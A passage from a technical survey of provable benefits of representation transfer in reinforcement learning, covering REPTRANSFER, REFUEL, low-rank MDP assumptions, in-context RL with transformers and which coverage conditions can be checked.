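H²·√( C(Φ)²·κ·d/(N·T) + κ·d/n ),

where C(Φ) measures the complexity of the class of possible features. With enough source data, only the second term matters. Learning the features in the target as well would multiply the required n by C(Φ)². If the features are 10 linear combinations of 1,000 raw inputs, this factor is about a million.

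The quantity κ describes how well the target samples cover the feature space, and it is large if some direction rarely appears in them. It cannot be smaller than d, and if one feature is active in only one sample out of 10,000, κ is at least 10,000. When κ is that large, the agent still has a great deal to learn even with almost perfect features. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing target samples according to the learned features. They also assume that the source tasks are diverse enough to involve all d features about equally.

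### Nearly as good as known features

In *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2023) require a generative model only for the source tasks. The agent explores the target task in the ordinary way. Their theorem has four main conditions.

- **Shared features:** all the tasks are low-rank MDPs with the same φ, which belongs to a class that the agent can search.
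- **Span:** for every next state s′, the target's μ(s′) is a linear combination of the sources' μ(s′). The coefficients may depend on s′.
- **Coverage:** in each source, some policy reaches all d directions of the true features.
- **Generative access:** the agent can sample the outcome of any state and action in each source.

The span condition means that any outcome that can follow a state and action in the target must also be able to follow them in at least one source.

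The algorithm, REPTRANSFER, works as follows.

1. It finds a policy for each source that explores the whole feature space.
2. For each pair of sources i and j, it runs the exploratory policy of i to some state and action, samples the next state from j, takes a random action there and samples the outcome from i.
3. It fits a single φ to all these samples, together with a separate μ for each source, by maximum likelihood.
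4. In the target, it keeps φ fixed, learns action values by linear regression, and adds a bonus for directions it has rarely explored.

With rewards of up to 1 per step, the regret over K target episodes is at most of order

ᾱ·H²·d^1.5·√K.

With known features, the same regression method has this regret without the factor ᾱ. This factor is the sum, over the sources, of each source's largest absolute coefficient across all next states. If the target is a fixed mixture of the sources, ᾱ is 1. It is large if the target often leads to states that are rare in every source.

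With d = 10, H = 10 and ᾱ = 1, the bound becomes informative after about 100,000 episodes. For the same values, with 4 actions, 5 sources and a million target episodes, the formula for source samples gives at least 6 × 10²³ per source, before constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that simulation takes almost no resources, but no simulator could supply that many samples.

### Why the sources must be mixed

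The second step of REPTRANSFER guards against learning features that work in each source but fail in the target. Suppose one source building has red walls, the other has blue walls, and the target has both. An agent that explores each source separately might give the entrance of the red building the same code as the exit of the blue one. Its features would be perfect in both sources, because the numbering of positions within a building is arbitrary. In the target, the agent would confuse the red entrance with the blue exit.

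Agarwal and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. For any pre-training algorithm without generative access, there is a set of tasks on which, with probability at least one half, every policy based only on the algorithm's features and the rewards loses at least 0.5 in the target. This holds even though all the tasks have the same underlying dynamics. Ordinary exploration of the sources is enough if every raw observation can occur in every source, but Agarwal and colleagues think this condition is generally too strong to hold in practice.

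The experiments used a simulated combination lock, in which one wrong action in 25 steps forfeits the reward. When all tasks had the same kinds of observation, REPTRANSFER solved the target task in about 7,800 episodes with generative access and 8,000 without. An agent given the true features needed 7,000, and a leading method that learned from scratch needed 181,000, with wide variation between runs. When the source tasks had entirely different observations, REPTRANSFER again took about 7,800 episodes with generative access but never solved the target without it. These counts exclude the samples collected from the source tasks.

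### Other conditions for sharing features

Cheng, Feng and colleagues had already proved in *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that ordinary exploration is enough under stronger assumptions.

| | Relation between target and sources | Access to sources and target | Main coverage condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Source tasks involve all the features | Generative in both | Target samples cover the learned features |
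| Cheng and colleagues | Target is close to one fixed combination of sources | Ordinary in both | Every state is reachable in every source |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Combination may vary with the next state | Generative in sources only | Each source covers the true features |

Cheng and colleagues also assume that a model with a small average error has a small error everywhere. With this assumption, their algorithm REFUEL can explore all the source tasks together, and its bound for the target task depends on the horizon and the number of features as it would if the features were known, plus a term for errors in φ.

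According to the REFUEL paper, the algorithm needs fewer samples per source task than separate learning once the number of sources exceeds order A/d⁵. This threshold is below one task in most cases of interest. With H, d and A all equal to 10, the bound for a single source is about 80 times smaller than the earlier single-task bound, and going from 1 source to 100 reduces it by less than 2%. Most of the stated improvement therefore comes from a better bound for exploration rather than from sharing. The comparison may understate the value of sharing, because it omits the logarithm of the number of possible feature functions, a term that is split across the tasks.

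*The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure* (Sam, Chen and Yu, 2024) extends the approach to cases where only the states or only the actions have a simple description. A recommender, for example, might describe thousands of films by a few genres but treat each of the user's moods separately. If each of M sources provides d such features, the target regret depends on (d·M)³ instead of the number of actions. Leaving the horizon aside, transfer improves the bound only if (d·M)³ is smaller than the number of actions. With 5 features per source and 2 sources, there must be more than 1,000 films. Adding sources makes the bound worse because the target can then combine features from all of them.

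Sam and colleagues also introduce a coefficient α that measures how hard it is to recover the target's features from the sources. Their algorithms need a number of source samples proportional to α² in three of the four settings they study, and they prove this dependence is the best possible. For low-rank MDPs, they calculate that the method of Agarwal and colleagues needs a number proportional to α⁵.

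Other papers make different assumptions about what the tasks share. *Provable Benefits of Multi-task RL under Non-Markovian Decision Making Processes* (2023) covers tasks in which the agent does not see the full state. In one example, the tasks are noisy variants of a single base task, and learning them jointly takes far fewer samples than learning them separately. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers linear MDPs whose rewards share a low-rank structure. It proves that an agent can recover this structure without the usual assumption of Gaussian features.

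### Transformers that learn in context

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can also carry knowledge from earlier tasks. For in-context reinforcement learning, engineers train it on records from many tasks and then fix its weights. It adapts to a new task only through its input, which includes everything that has happened in that task so far, so it is mathematically a policy with memory.

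The averaging argument for domain randomization therefore applies here too. Mutti and Tamar note that the policy with the best average over M equally likely tasks has regret in each task of at most order M times that of any other algorithm.

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) give a more specific guarantee in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They train a transformer to predict the best action in a given state from a sample of experience in the same environment. If it learns to predict perfectly, it carries out posterior sampling, which means it acts as if it had drawn an environment at random, according to each one's probability given its experience, and followed the best policy for that environment. In the corridor example with equally likely buildings, the robot would have a 50% chance of taking the corridor on its first trip. After one failure in the corridor,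 the probability of the safer building would fall to 13%, and so would the robot's chance of taking the corridor on its next trip.

Known regret bounds of order √K for posterior sampling then apply to the transformer. If no task is more than C times as likely in deployment as in training, the bound grows by a factor of at most C. There is no guarantee for a type of building that never occurred in training.

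*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2023) deals with finite training data. Its bound on the difference between the transformer and the algorithm it imitates shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training records. The bound also contains a factor for how differently the imitated algorithm and the algorithm that collected the records behave. This factor is 1 if the two algorithms are the same, but it can grow exponentially with the length of the records, as coverage coefficients do. The paper also shows that transformers of moderate size can implement a standard optimistic exploration algorithm for finite MDPs. Neither paper proves that ordinary training will find suitable weights.

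### Which conditions can be checked

Some of these conditions are easy to test. An engineer knows whether a simulator allows arbitrary states to be sampled. Coverage of the learned features in the target data is also measurable, since it depends only on the learned φ and the data. Cheng and colleagues point out that this makes their coverage condition for offline learning easy to check. PCE checks whether its list of policies is too long for the sample, and draws more environments if it is.

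The coverage condition of Agarwal and colleagues is harder to verify because it concerns the true features, which are unknown. Their span condition involves the target's transition probabilities, so source data alone cannot confirm it. Tirinzoni and colleagues advise treating the constants in their error limits, which depend on the unknown tasks, as adjustable settings. Chai and colleagues describe direct assumptions about how similar value functions are as "generally untestable in practice", which is one reason they place their own assumption on rewards.

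An agent can estimate the gap Γ between known tasks from earlier data, but the estimate does not include task types that it has never met. If 1% of buildings are of a particular type, a robot has a 37% chance of meeting none of them in its first 100 buildings, and a 5% chance of meeting none in about 300.
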